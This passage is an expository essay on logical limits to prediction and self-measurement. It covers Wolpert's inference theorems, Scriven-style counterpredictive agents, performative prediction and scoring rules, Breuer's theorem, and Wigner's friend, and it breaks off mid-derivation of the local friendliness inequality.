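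Waiting until after noon doesn't help, because the definition of weak inference doesn't mention the order of events. A device that answers at one o'clock faces a similar question about noon, however good its records are. Adding more devices doesn't help either, because a team of demons with an overseer who chooses which of them answers each question counts as a single device. A scientific community that publishes one answer to each question fails for the same reason.

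### Alice and Bob

Bob can't reliably say whether his own answer is "no". Wolpert's second theorem shows that Bob and Alice can't both reliably say this about each other's answers if their setups are independent, meaning that every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Wolpert calls such devices *distinguishable*.

Suppose we ask Bob, "Is Alice answering 'yes'?" and ask Alice, "Is Bob answering 'no'?" Bob is right only if their answers are the same, and Alice is right only if they are different, so at least one of them is wrong. If each could infer the other, each would have a setup that guaranteed a right answer to the question they were asked. Because the setups are independent, both would occur together in some history, where the two answers would have to be both the same and different.

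Wolpert also illustrates the theorem with a grid. Each square contains a purple particle and a yellow particle, each pointing up or down. The purple device's setup is a row, and it answers "yes" if the purple particle points up. The yellow device's setup is a column, and it answers "yes" if the yellow particle points up. To infer the yellow device's answer, the purple device needs one row where the two particles point the same way in every square and another where they point in opposite directions in every square.

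| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | same | same | same |
| Row 2 | opposite | opposite | opposite |

The yellow device would also need one column with "same" all the way down and another with "opposite" all the way down. But every column crosses both of these rows, so neither column can exist, however many rows or columns are added.

The purple device can still infer the yellow one, so the theorem rules out only inference in both directions. The theorem also requires the two setups to be independent. Suppose a single switch sets up both devices, and their answers always match when the switch is up and always differ when it is down. Each device can then infer the other, because the combination of setups that causes the contradiction never occurs.

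### One device that can emulate the rest

Weak inference concerns one variable at a time. A computer that emulates another must reproduce the other's output for every input, and Wolpert defines a corresponding relation between devices. Device A *strongly infers* device B if, for every setup of B and every yes/no question about B's answer, A has a setup that puts B into that setup and guarantees that A answers the question correctly. We can always meet the apparent requirement that A control B by treating whoever sets up B as part of A.

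Two devices can't strongly infer each other. If A strongly infers B, it can emulate B and so infer anything B can. If B could infer A's answer, then A could infer its own answer, which the first theorem rules out. So B can't even weakly infer A. This argument doesn't require the devices' setups to be independent.

It follows that a universe contains at most one device that strongly infers all the others. Wolpert, "somewhat tongue in cheek", calls this and the result about Alice and Bob a "monotheism theorem". But a universe may contain no such device, and if there is one, it can't infer its own answer. Wolpert also treats a device at a later time as a separate device, so one that keeps working in the same way can strongly infer all the others at only one moment, and it needs infinitely many possible setups to do so.

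Wolpert proves a different kind of limit for devices that represent which question they are answering. Suppose Alice can consider 10 questions and answer each with "yes" or "no". That makes 20 combinations of question and answer. To ask about each one, Bob needs at least 20 questions. He then has at least 40 combinations, so Alice needs at least 40 questions to ask about all of his, but she has only 10. The same problem arises for any finite number of questions, so at least one of the two can't ask, let alone answer, every question about the other. This limit resembles Emmy's problem of being smaller than her world more than it resembles the puzzle about the computer's screen.

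### Being right most of the time

The two demon theorems concern guaranteed answers, but people often settle for answers that are probably right. Wolpert therefore assigns probabilities to the histories and defines a device's *accuracy*. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1. To get the accuracy, we take the device's average score on each question about Γ, using the best setup for that question, and then average over the questions. A device that is always right has an accuracy of 1, and one that tosses a coin has 0.

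Suppose that Alice and Bob each have two equally likely setups, and that their setups are statistically independent. If *ε*<sub>A</sub> and *ε*<sub>B</sub> are their accuracies in inferring each other, then

*ε*<sub>A</sub> × *ε*<sub>B</sub> ≤ 1/4.

This result limits how accurate both devices can be at once, because Wolpert multiplies their accuracies. In his introduction, he instead describes it as a result about the product of two probabilities of error, similar in form to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

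To derive it, let *z*<sub>ij</sub> be the probability that the two answers agree when Bob has setup *i* and Alice has setup *j*, and write *r* = *z*<sub>11</sub> − *z*<sub>22</sub> and *s* = *z*<sub>12</sub> − *z*<sub>21</sub>. Then

*ε*<sub>B</sub> = |*r* + *s*| / 2 and *ε*<sub>A</sub> = |*r* − *s*| / 2.

The product of the two accuracies is |*r*² − *s*²| / 4, which can't exceed 1/4 because *r* and *s* are between −1 and 1. The same formulas imply the stronger limit that their sum can't exceed 1. If Bob is always right, Alice can do no better than toss a coin. If they are equally accurate, each can reach an accuracy of 1/2, which means giving the right answer about three times in four. They can do this, for instance, by always being right about one question and guessing the other.

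This limit depends on statistical independence, which is more demanding than distinguishability. In an example of Wolpert's, every combination of setups is possible but some are rare. Suppose that both devices use their first setup to answer whether the other's answer is "yes", and their second to answer whether it is "no". Both use their first setup 94% of the time, and each of the other three combinations occurs 2% of the time. The answers agree in the common combination and differ in the others. Alice and Bob are then both right unless they use different setups, which happens 4% of the time and makes one of them wrong. Each has an accuracy of about 0.98. Making the three rare combinations rarer brings both accuracies as close to 1 as we like, so Wolpert describes the second theorem as "barely true" when probabilities are considered. Probabilities don't weaken the first theorem in this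 way, because a device that has to say whether its own answer is "no" is wrong every time.

### From inference to knowledge

Weak inference allows lucky answers, so it falls short of knowledge. Wolpert later added conditions to define *physical knowledge*. To know that a variable has a certain value throughout some set of histories, a device must infer the variable, and within that set it must be able to answer "yes" to the question about that value and "no" to the questions about the others. By this standard, the device in the three-history table can know that the lamp is on but never that it is off, because it never correctly answers "yes" when asked whether the lamp is off.

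Many earlier theories of knowledge imply that anyone who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them, so someone who knows the axioms of arithmetic would know every theorem. Wolpert's theory avoids this. Suppose a thermometer shows only whether the temperature is exactly 10 °C. If it shows "yes", we can work out that the temperature is above freezing. But it would show "no" at both 5 °C and −5 °C, so it doesn't show in general whether the temperature is above freezing. Both demon theorems also apply to physical knowledge, because physical knowledge requires weak inference.

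### What Wolpert assumes

Wolpert doesn't assume chaos or quantum mechanics, and his theorems hold even in a universe with finitely many possible states. They apply even to devices that could solve problems no computer can solve, or send signals faster than light. The devices also don't need to be able to refer to themselves, as the question about *V* shows.

He does assume that a device must always answer "yes" or "no". A commenter on *Laplace's Demon* (2014), a post on a blog about the theory of computing, pointed out that anyone who agrees to answer honestly in this way can be tricked into a promise. We could ask them, "Is your answer to this question the same as your answer would be to 'Will you give me all your money?'" Either answer commits them to paying.

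The post also discusses Josef Rukavicka's shorter argument against Laplace's demon. You ask a predictor whether you will watch television or listen to the radio this evening, then do whichever it didn't predict. The post objects that the prediction might not be ready by the evening, and that you might not be free to choose differently. Neither objection affects Wolpert's proof, which doesn't depend on timing or require anyone to react to the answer. Another commenter noted that a simple machine could replace the person, but that the argument would still rule out only infallible public predictions on demand. Wolpert's device fails even if its answer stays private, because the question is about the answer itself.

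### How far the limits reach

Wolpert proved that every device inside the universe has some question it can't answer. He didn't prove that some quantities are beyond every such device, as Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* says he did. Similarly, nobody can see their own face directly, but this doesn't mean that there is a face nobody can see.

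Wolpert's definitions even allow a device for any given variable, as long as there are at least three possible histories. We can take two histories in which the variable has different values, give the device a unique setup in each, and have it answer "no" in both. Whatever value we ask about, the variable has a different value in at least one of these histories, so "no" is correct there. This is the same trick as in history *b*, and such a device may be impossible to build. Some variables may still be unknowable in practice, but that doesn't follow from the theorems.

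The failures that Wolpert's theorems guarantee concern a device's own answer, other devices' answers, and variables that depend on these answers, such as whether the universe is in *V*. Neptune's position isn't such a variable unless someone connects the planet to the device. The theorems allow a device to predict the position of every planet correctly, and another device may be able to predict the first device's answer. Wolpert says that the limits are unavoidable but often "not relevant", because we usually want a device to answer particular questions, not all of them.

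In Wolpert's framework, physicists could discover all the laws of physics and still be unable to answer every question about their own answers. The laws determine which histories belong to *U* and are the same in every history, so they aren't a variable that a device could fail to infer. Some readers have nevertheless drawn larger conclusions. The physicist Philippe Binder suggested that researchers looking for unified laws can hope for nothing better than a "theory of almost everything", and the title of Live Science's *Why There Can't Be a Theory of Everything* goes further.

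The theorems don't support the totality claim either. Every history in *U* has a definite value for the device's answer and for everything else. Even the question the device cannot answer has a correct answer in each row of the three-history table. Wolpert therefore assumes a complete set of facts and proves that no device can answer every question about them.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Scientific American that this limit had "always seemed pretty obvious" and doubted that Laplace would have disagreed, though he thought it useful to spell out the assumptions. Wolpert agrees that some of the proofs are "almost trivial" but thinks their implications make them interesting. A commenter on *Laplace's Demon* asked whether the implications matter, since few people would complain about a demon that predicted the stock market perfectly but failed on paradoxical questions. Computer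 science has interesting problems that no program can solve, but the commenter didn't know of any practical question that the demon couldn't answer.

More detailed models may give more informative limits. Wolpert's theorems apply equally to memory and prediction, but *The View from Within* (2026) concludes that embedded observers generally face fewer limits when inferring the past than when predicting the future. How much they can learn also depends on the information they start with.

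The limit may also matter to engineers when a machine's forecasts can affect what it forecasts. Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, describe how to build an experiment around any predictor with a fixed time limit so that it predicts the outcome wrongly. In their simplest design, a photon passes through an interferometer, which splits its path in two and then recombines the paths. The predictor receives a full description of the experiment and forecasts which of two detectors will register the photon. A controller then adjusts one of the paths so that, in the ideal case, the photon reaches the other detector. The contradiction doesn't depend on quantum mechanics, and an ordinary computer could produce it too.

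The predictor fails because its forecast can affect the result during the same run. Wani and colleagues propose preventing the experiment's description from influencing the controls through the predictor. Engineers could still store the description, audit it or use it to set up later runs. The machine would be somewhat less flexible because it could not use an analysis of its current run to change that run, but its predictor would avoid this particular contradiction.

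## Can a prediction allow for its own effects?

The predictor in the photon experiment failed because a controller used its forecast to produce the opposite result. People react to forecasts too. Several writers have argued that even a good forecaster cannot allow for these reactions when the forecast reaches the person it is about.

### Popper and MacKay

In 1950, Popper argued that no machine could fully predict its own future, even in a deterministic world. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, distinguish three arguments in his work. Two concern a machine's information about itself. To predict what it will do, the machine needs a description of its present state, but producing the description changes that state. A diarist who tries to record everything she does today has the same problem, because she must also record that she is writing the diary.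 In the other argument, Popper uses Gödel's theorem to argue that a machine cannot predict whether it will be able to answer a certain mathematical question about itself. Rummens and Cuypers reply that engineers could build a machine that rejects mathematical questions, and that its error messages would be easy to predict.

The brain scientist Donald MacKay credited Popper with the basic idea and applied it to human choices in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* Suppose that you are choosing between porridge and prunes for breakfast, and that your brain is deterministic. An observer who knew the full state of your brain, and everything that was about to affect it, could work out your choice if he kept his forecast from you. But reading the forecast would change your brain, so he would have started from the wrong state. If he allowed for this change, he would also have to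 allow for the effects of the revised forecast, and so on in an "endless regression". MacKay used this to separate voluntary from involuntary actions. If someone tells you that you are about to sneeze, you will sneeze anyway, but if someone tells you that you will choose porridge, you have another chance to make up your mind. He concluded that you can be responsible for your choice even if your brain is deterministic.

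However, reading a prediction can change your brain without changing what you choose for breakfast. If you hate prunes, you can read that you will choose porridge and still choose it. Takács also overlooks this possibility in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, where Peter reads a computer's forecast of his own decision on a monitor. Takács concludes that Peter can never predict his decisions with certainty, because reading the forecast gives his brain new information. But that information makes the forecast wrong only if it changes what Peter decides.

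MacKay also argued that a statement about what someone will do is true only if it would remain true whether or not she heard and believed it. On this view, no statement about a future choice is true or false beforehand. Rummens and Cuypers find this implausible, because what people do depends partly on what they hear.

### An agent who defies every forecast

Scriven (1965) noticed in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that people can defeat forecasts that nobody has announced. For example, an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver infers that the agent expects another accident, and may prove the agent wrong by driving more carefully.

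Scriven then imagined a person who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option she gets. She knows all the information the predictor has about her and has time to work out what it implies. Suppose it implies that she will order tea. She will work this out and order coffee. So the information either implies something false or implies nothing about her order. Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help the predictor, since she can calculate it herself. Scriven concluded that such a prediction can't be made, even in secret.

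She may fail to defeat a predictor who has information she doesn't know about. She also can't defeat two predictors at once if tea and coffee are the only drinks and one predictor says "tea" while the other says "coffee".

A year later, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis and Jane Richardson pointed out that the argument has a hidden premise, that both the predictor and the agent can finish their calculations. If the predictor runs out of time, its failure shows only that it was too slow, and if the agent runs out of time, she can't know which forecast to defy. But each is calculating what the other will calculate. If each needs an hour more computing time than the other has, we can give either of them enough time, but not both.

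Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor there could be an agent who defeats it. Scriven wanted a single agent who could defeat every predictor, which is a stronger claim. The first claim doesn't imply the second, just as every whole number has a larger one but no whole number is larger than all the others.

Rummens and Cuypers avoid this race by making the predictor write down its forecast and reveal it while there is still time to react. The agent then only has to read it, and a very simple machine can take her place. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes a red light when someone enters the forecast "green", and a green light when someone enters "red". This is a counterpredictive device, a machine that is shown a prediction of its behaviour and then does the opposite. If *P* is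 the prediction and *A* is the action, a correct forecast requires *P* = *A*, but the device ensures that *A* = not-*P*. Together these give

*P* = not-*P*,

which has no solution. Extra speed or knowledge wouldn't help the predictor. The reversal is the same as in the diagonal argument, except that a physical process carries it out after a short delay.

### Correct predictions that nobody can reveal

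It is still possible to predict the box. Suppose a predictor enters "red" whenever it can't find a correct answer. The box will then flash green, and anyone who knows about this default can say so in advance. As Rummens (2022) notes in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, even the predictor can calculate the correct answer and store it in its memory. But it can't reveal that answer to the box without making it false, because entering "green" would make the box flash red.

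Rummens and Cuypers think that Scriven missed this distinction. He showed that the predictor can't reach the right answer, and inferred that the information doesn't imply one. In a deterministic universe, the initial state *U*<sub>0</sub> fixes both the prediction and the action:

*P* = *g*(*U*<sub>0</sub>) and *A* = *h*(*U*<sub>0</sub>).

An observer outside the universe can calculate *A* and make a separate prediction, *P*\*, equal to it. A predictor inside the universe is right only if *P* = *A*, but the initial state has already fixed both values, and nothing guarantees that they match.

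Being inside the universe does not by itself cause the failure. An astronomer's computer exerts a tiny gravitational pull on Jupiter, but she can ignore it when she predicts the planet's position. Even with the box, she can write a correct forecast in a notebook if somebody else enters the input. Wolpert's theorems concern a different case, in which a device fails to answer a question about its own answer, even if nobody hears that answer.

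Ismael asks why determinism doesn't guarantee an infallible predictor. In Newton's physics, even a complete list of past events doesn't determine what happens next unless we add that nothing is missing from it, because an unlisted body might interfere. Someone inside the universe could go on adding to the list forever without learning that it was complete. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone inside could know everything Laplace's demon knows, but it doesn't explain the failure with the box, whose wiring could fit on a table. Ismael explains that failure differently. Even if the predictor has all the information about the past, every route from that information to the flash passes through its own prediction.

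Victor Gijsbers proposed that the problem comes from computation, and that a predictor could fail even if it revealed nothing and was outside the universe. As Takács describes it, Gijsbers's agent runs the procedure a predictor would use to predict her, then does the opposite of the result. A predictor outside the universe would therefore also fail if it used that procedure. Gijsbers derives this from Turing's proof about whether programs halt.

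Rummens accepts that the example is technically correct but calls its conditions artificial, and notes that other counterpredictive cases, such as the box, involve no such undecidable problem. A predictor can also defeat Gijsbers's agent with a different procedure: simulating her step by step, which will produce her decision if she ever makes one. Takács goes too far in concluding that nobody could ever predict a deterministic system. Turing's proof rules out a single program that works in every case, but we can still predict some deterministic systems, such as a traffic light.

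*Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the paradox has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. That is right if "predictable" means that the laws and the initial state imply what will happen. But a person still cannot correctly tell the box what it will do.

### When a forecast can come true

In 1968, the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that a man in a deterministic universe might read a book that correctly described his whole life, including his future. Its predictions would already allow for the effects of his reading them. Rummens and Cuypers admit that such a book is possible but call it a "quirky exception". Each prediction would have to satisfy

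*P* = *f*(*P*),

where *f*(*P*) is what happens after the man reads *P*. The prediction would be a fixed point of *f*. They think that equations of this kind generally have no solution.

For a single yes/no prediction, this is too pessimistic. There are only four ways to respond to a forecast of red or green:

| Response | After "red" | After "green" | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
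| Always red | red | red | red |
| Always green | green | green | green |
| Obey | red | green | both |
| Defy | green | red | none |

Of the four responses, only defiance makes a correct forecast impossible. Ismael compares a decision to the third row, because a decision makes itself true. Rummens and Cuypers' doubts are more reasonable when applied to a whole book of predictions. If the book contained 20 predictions, and the reader's response to each was independently equally likely to be any of the four, the chance that all 20 could come true would be (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3%.

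Many forecasts are about quantities, which gives the forecaster more options. In 1954, Herbert Simon showed that an election forecast could be correct even if voters reacted to it. That year, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made a similar argument about prices. If farmers expect a high price for wheat, they plant more of it, and the larger harvest lowers the price. Grunberg and Modigliani argued that if someone can predict the price correctly in private, some public forecast will also be correct, as long as the price stays within limits and doesn't jump in response to small changes in the forecast.

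Suppose that a party would win 48% of the vote if nobody published a poll. Some voters like to back a winner, so if a pollster publishes a share *p*, the party's actual share is

0.40 + 0.25*p*.

If she publishes 48%, the party gets 52%. If she allows for this and publishes 52%, it gets 53%, and publishing 53% gives it 53.25%. This looks like MacKay's endless regression, but the corrections keep shrinking, and she can find where they lead without going through them one by one. She needs a value of *p* for which

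*p* = 0.40 + 0.25*p*,

so 0.75*p* = 0.40, and *p* is about 53.3%. If she publishes 53.3%, the party gets 53.3%.

This works whenever the response has no jumps. If she publishes 0%, the actual share can't be lower than her forecast, and if she publishes 100%, it can't be higher. So as she raises the forecast from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal at some point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to several candidates.

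The pollster still has to know how voters will respond, which is hard to learn when each election happens only once. Her forecast also changes the result. In a two-party election, a party that would have lost without the poll wins after she predicts that it will, so her correct forecast doesn't describe how the election would have gone without it.

People's response to a forecast can have more than one fixed point, meaning that more than one forecast would come true if published. If depositors hear that a bank is about to fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail, but if they hear that it is safe, they may leave their money there and keep it safe. The forecaster can't choose between these forecasts on accuracy alone.

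### Jumps and probabilities

Now suppose the party's supporters stay at home when they expect to win. If the published share is below 50%, many of them vote and the party gets 60%. If it is 50% or more, the party gets 40%. No published share can be correct, because any forecast below 50% is too low and any other forecast is too high. A correct forecast would exist if the result fell continuously from 60% to 40% as the published share rose, instead of jumping at 50%.

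The light box has the same problem, since it has no colour between red and green. A forecaster can avoid this by announcing a probability, if the box responds smoothly to that too. Suppose the box flashes green with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the announced probability of green. If she announces that green is certain, the box never flashes green. But if she announces one half, it flashes green with probability one half, so her forecast is correct.

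Scriven thought that his agent could defeat statistical forecasts too. If a predictor says that she will choose from a certain set of options *r*% of the time, she can do so (100 − *r*)% of the time instead. This rule fails when *r* is 50. She could still defeat that forecast by choosing from the set every time she hears "50%", but her response would then have a jump at 50%.

The forecast of one half is correct, but it does not specify which light will flash. Someone using it to bet on a single flash would do no better than by tossing a coin. Over 1,000 trials, however, we can use it to predict about 500 green flashes.

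The box also has to behave randomly for this to work. If its wiring is deterministic, it will flash one particular colour after someone enters "one half", and a bystander who knows the wiring can predict which. The forecaster may know the colour too, so the probability she announces reflects only what she can safely enter.

### Learning from data that a forecast has changed

Computer scientists study similar problems under the name "performative prediction", which comes from a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues. One of their examples is a lender who charges higher interest to people who seem likely to default. The higher payments make default more likely, so the lender trains its next model on data that the previous model affected.

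Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would better fit the data that result from its use, so retraining on those data doesn't change it. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the smallest error of all models when each is tested on the data that result from its own use. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people's reactions are weak enough and the measure of error meets certain conditions.

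A forecast that proves exactly right can have a larger average error than one that proves wrong. Suppose the lender gives every borrower the same predicted probability of default, *p*, and the share who then default is 0.10 + 0.80*p*. If he forecasts 20%, 26% default. If he updates his forecast to 26%, 30.8% default, and further updates bring him closer to the fixed point of 50%, where his forecast is exactly right. But if we count a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, his average squared error at 50% is 0.25. If he had forecast 0%, only 10% of borrowers would have defaulted, and the error would have been 0.10. The false forecast gets a better score because it makes the borrowers' outcomes more alike. He would get the same score by forecasting 100%, which would make 90% of them default.

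Proper scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting what they believe, as long as their reports don't affect the outcome. Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues studied what happens when reports do affect it in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (2023). In that case, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes will happen after making it. For yes/no questions where the report has limited influence, we can design rules that bring the best report as close as we like to a fixed point, meaning a report that matches that belief. The researchers proved that this is impossible for questions with more than two possible answers.

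## Can an observer measure a system that contains it?

A forecast can come true if the forecaster allows for how people will react to it. Measuring a system from inside is difficult even if nobody reacts to the result, because the instrument is one part of the system and its reading has to represent the state of the whole, including the instrument.

### Breuer's theorem

In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995), Thomas Breuer proved that observers cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains them. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the laws are deterministic.

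A state is a full description of a system at one moment. The apparatus is whatever physically holds the result, including the observer's brain if necessary. When the whole system is in state *s*, the apparatus is in some state of its own, which we can write *r*(*s*). The proof needs three assumptions:

- The observer's only evidence about the whole is the present state of the apparatus, which we can call the reading.
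- The apparatus is only part of the system, so at least two states of the whole, *s* and *s*′, differ only outside it. For these, *r*(*s*) = *r*(*s*′).
- The observer's conclusion is consistent with the reading. From reading *a*, she never infers a state of the whole in which the apparatus has some other reading.

Suppose she could distinguish *s* from *s*′. Then some reading *a* would leave *s* open and rule out *s*′, and some reading *b* would leave *s*′ open and rule out *s*. By the third assumption, *a* = *r*(*s*) and *b* = *r*(*s*′). But *r*(*s*) = *r*(*s*′), so a single reading would both leave *s* open and rule it out, which is impossible. The proof doesn't depend on how states change over time, so it holds whether or not the laws are deterministic.

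A world of three bits makes this concrete. The first two bits are the apparatus and the last is an object.

| Reading | States of the world it leaves open |
|---|---|
| 00 | 000, 001 |
| 01 | 010, 011 |
| 10 | 100, 101 |
| 11 | 110, 111 |

The world has eight states and the apparatus has only four readings, but it can still measure the object. Suppose the second bit always copies the third. Then only 000, 011, 100 and 111 occur, and each reading identifies one of them. The observer can know the whole present state as long as something guarantees that the copying works. She can't check the copying from the reading, because 01 appears both in 011, where the copy is right, and in 010, where it is wrong.

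Someone outside the three-bit world, with three bits of memory of her own, could record all eight of its states and so check the copy. But she and the small world together form a six-bit world with 64 states, and her memory can hold only eight different readings. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* describes the same regress: a second observer can establish whether the first observed perfectly, but then faces the same problem about herself. As with Wolpert's limits, each observer misses something, but nothing is hidden from all of them.

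A later measurement can also help, because the theorem is about present states. Suppose the world is in state 010 or 011 at noon, and the second and third bits then swap. At one o'clock, the second bit has the value that the object had at noon. Two bits still have only four readings, so the apparatus can't identify all eight earlier states, but any two that gave the same reading at noon may give different readings later.

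### Complete knowledge of an earlier state

The bits in this example swap places without side effects, but real instruments usually disturb what they measure. *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves, 2024) studies this disturbance in a simple deterministic world of classical particles, each with a position and a momentum. Observers are also made of particles, but only the positions of those particles serve as records, like the needle on a dial.

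In this world, a pointer that starts at 0 can move to match an object's position, but this changes the object's momentum by the pointer's own momentum, which the observer can't read. A pointer can record the object's momentum instead, but then the object's position changes by the pointer's momentum.

Suppose an object has position 3 and momentum 7. A pointer with momentum 2 records the object's momentum. Then a second pointer, with momentum 1, records the object's position.

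| | Position | Momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Before both measurements | 3 | 7 |
| Between the measurements | 5 | 7 |
| After both measurements | 5 | 6 |
| What the pointers recorded | 5 | 7 |

The records perfectly describe the object between the measurements, but they give the wrong position at the start and the wrong momentum at the end. The observer can therefore know a complete state of the object, but only a past one that her first measurement helped produce.

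The observer might try to measure the first pointer's momentum in advance and correct for it. That would take another pointer, which would shift the first one's position by an amount that depends on its own unknown momentum. Adding more pointers doesn't remove the uncertainty, because each has an unknown momentum of its own. The result resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty relation, even though every particle in this world has an exact position and momentum at all times.

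In *The View from Within*, the same three researchers asked what happens if an observer's record is her entire physical state, including momentum. If her instruments start in a partly unknown state, she still can't learn more than half of the object's variables by a measurement that would give the same result when repeated. She could learn them all by swapping states with the object, but that would leave the object in her instruments' earlier state. If her instruments start in an exactly known state and she is large enough compared with the object, the limit disappears. Being inside the world is therefore not enough to produce the limit, which also depends on what she knows about her instruments at the start.

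Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, gives a diagonal argument based on disturbance. If measuring a value always changes it, no measurement can give the value the system would have had unmeasured. He accepts that in classical physics we could make the change as small as we like, for example by attaching a very light pendulum to a very heavy one, but quantum mechanics sets a minimum. Breuer's theorem is more general in this respect, since even an instrument that disturbed nothing would have too few readings to distinguish every state of the system that contains it.

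### The automaton that measures itself

Breuer derived a corollary for quantum mechanics. Two quantum systems can be entangled, which means that their joint state relates their measurement results without fixing either result. Suppose that an apparatus and an object are in the entangled state

(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩) / √2,

where the first symbol in each pair describes the apparatus and the second the object. Anyone who looks will find both at 0 half the time and both at 1 half the time. But that would also happen if someone had tossed a coin and prepared either |0⟩|0⟩ or |1⟩|1⟩. To tell the cases apart, we have to make a different measurement on each part, asking whether it is in the state |0⟩ + |1⟩ or |0⟩ − |1⟩. The answers for the two parts always match if they are entangled, and match only half the time if someone tossed a coin. An outsider can make this comparison. According to the corollary,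 observers can't measure such correlations between themselves and something else.

*Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* objects that the two cases are alike for the apparatus only on average. After the coin toss, the apparatus is definitely at 0 or definitely at 1 on each run. In the entangled state it is neither, so perhaps an observer could notice the difference. Breuer's general theorem would still hold, because it needs only one pair of states that the apparatus can't distinguish. But the objection raises the question of what an observer in an entangled state sees, which the theorem doesn't answer.

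In the 1980s, the philosopher David Albert described a machine that seems to take advantage of its position inside. It measures whether a particle's spin is up or down and stores the result. If the machine and the particle obey the ordinary quantum equations throughout, they can end up in the state

(|up⟩|"up"⟩ + |down⟩|"down"⟩) / √2,

where the quotation marks indicate what is in the memory. Let *W* be the question "Are the particle and the memory together in this state?" The answer is certain to be "yes", and an engineer who knows how the machine works can predict it. If she reads the memory instead, she might find "up". But reading it destroys the entanglement, and a test of *W* would then give "yes" only half the time. She can't know both the answer to *W* and the stored result. The machine, however, apparently has "up" in its memory and can also calculate that the answer to *W* is "yes".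 *The Gödelizing Quantum-Mechanical Automata* presents this as a way for the machine to get round a restriction that still applies to any other machine observing it.

The philosopher Bradley Monton replied in *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement* (1998) that people had drawn the wrong conclusion from such examples. He argued that we can predict and measure the values of two incompatible quantities, but can't *know* both at the same time. There is good reason to be cautious about the machine's apparent knowledge, because its prediction about *W* follows from its design and would be the same if the memory held "down". The entangled state also includes both "up" and "down" and favours neither, so the machine knows its own result only if there is a fact, beyond the quantum state, about which result it got.

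### Wigner's friend

The physicist Eugene Wigner published a similar thought experiment in 1961, with a person in place of the machine. In it, Wigner's friend measures a particle's spin in a sealed laboratory while Wigner waits outside. Textbook quantum mechanics has two rules for how states change. The state of an isolated system changes smoothly and deterministically, but during a measurement the state "collapses" at random to one of the possible results. The friend applies the collapse rule and concludes that the spin is, say, up. Wigner regards the laboratory as isolated, so he applies the smooth rule and assigns the laboratory the same entangled state as Albert's machine.

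They can't both describe a single objective state. If Wigner had complete control over the laboratory, he could test *W* on everything in it. The smooth rule implies that he would always get "yes", whereas if the friend's measurement had collapsed the state, he would get "yes" half the time. One response is that quantum mechanics stops applying somewhere between particles and people. Otherwise, we have to ask whether the friend's result is a fact for Wigner too.

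Hansen and Wolf (2018), in *The Measurement Problem Is the “Measurement” Problem*, doubt that the contradiction is real. Deriving it requires representing the friend's experience of seeing "up" by a symbol in the theory, and they argue that no formal language can fully capture what it is to have observed something. They don't present this as a proof. It is also unclear that stating the problem requires fully capturing the experience, since a record that Wigner could read if he opened the door would be enough.

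The University of Vienna paper *Is the past (and future) there when nobody looks?* shows that the usual assumptions for predicting future observations from past ones can't all hold for Wigner's friend. If Wigner's operations can alter the friend's memory, the friend can't simply treat an earlier result as a fixed starting point.

### The local friendliness theorem

In the thought experiment, the friend's result might still be an ordinary fact that Wigner's description omits. Bong, Utreras-Alarcón and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the reality of Wigner's friend's observations*, proved a theorem, published in *Nature Physics* in 2020, that makes this view much harder to maintain. They used the physicist Časlav Brukner's version of the experiment, in which two friends, Charlie and Debbie, work in separate laboratories and each measure one of a pair of entangled particles. Alice controls Charlie's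 laboratory and Bob controls Debbie's. Alice can open the door and ask Charlie what he saw, or she can reverse everything that happened in the laboratory, erasing his memory, and measure the particle herself. Bob has the same options.

The theorem concerns three assumptions, which Bong and colleagues together call "local friendliness":

- *Absoluteness of observed events:* if someone observes a result, it is a single real event and not relative to anyone.
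- *Locality:* Alice's choice of measurement doesn't affect the probabilities of Bob's distant results, and his doesn't affect hers.
- *No superdeterminism:* their choices are not correlated with what the friends have already seen.

If Alice and Bob can perform any quantum operation on their friends, quantum mechanics predicts results that violate at least one of these. A version with just one friend, Charlie, shows why. Count every result as +1 or −1. Alice's result is *A*₁ if she asks Charlie and *A*₂ if she erases his memory and measures the particle. Bob has two ordinary measurements, *B* and *B*′. Angle brackets stand for averages over many runs, and the quantity of interest is

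*S* = ⟨*A*₁*B*⟩ + ⟨*A*₁*B*′⟩ + ⟨*A*₂*B*⟩ − ⟨*A*₂*B*′⟩.

By absoluteness, Charlie saw some result *c* on every run, even when Alice later erased it. Take the runs with a particular *c*, and let *α*, *β* and *β*′ be the averages of *A*₂, *B* and *B*′ on those runs. By locality, these don't depend on what the person at the other end chose to measure. Since *A*₁ is just *c*, the first two terms add up to *c*(*β* + *β*′), which is at most |*β* + *β*′|. For the other two terms, we need the fact that if two quantities are always +1 or −1 and have averages *x* and *y*, the average of their product lies between |*x* + *y*| − 1 and 1 − |*x* − *y*|. So

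⟨*A*₂*B*⟩ − ⟨*A*₂*B*′⟩ ≤ 2 − |*α* − *β*| − |*α* + *β*′| ≤ 2 − |*β* + *β*′|.

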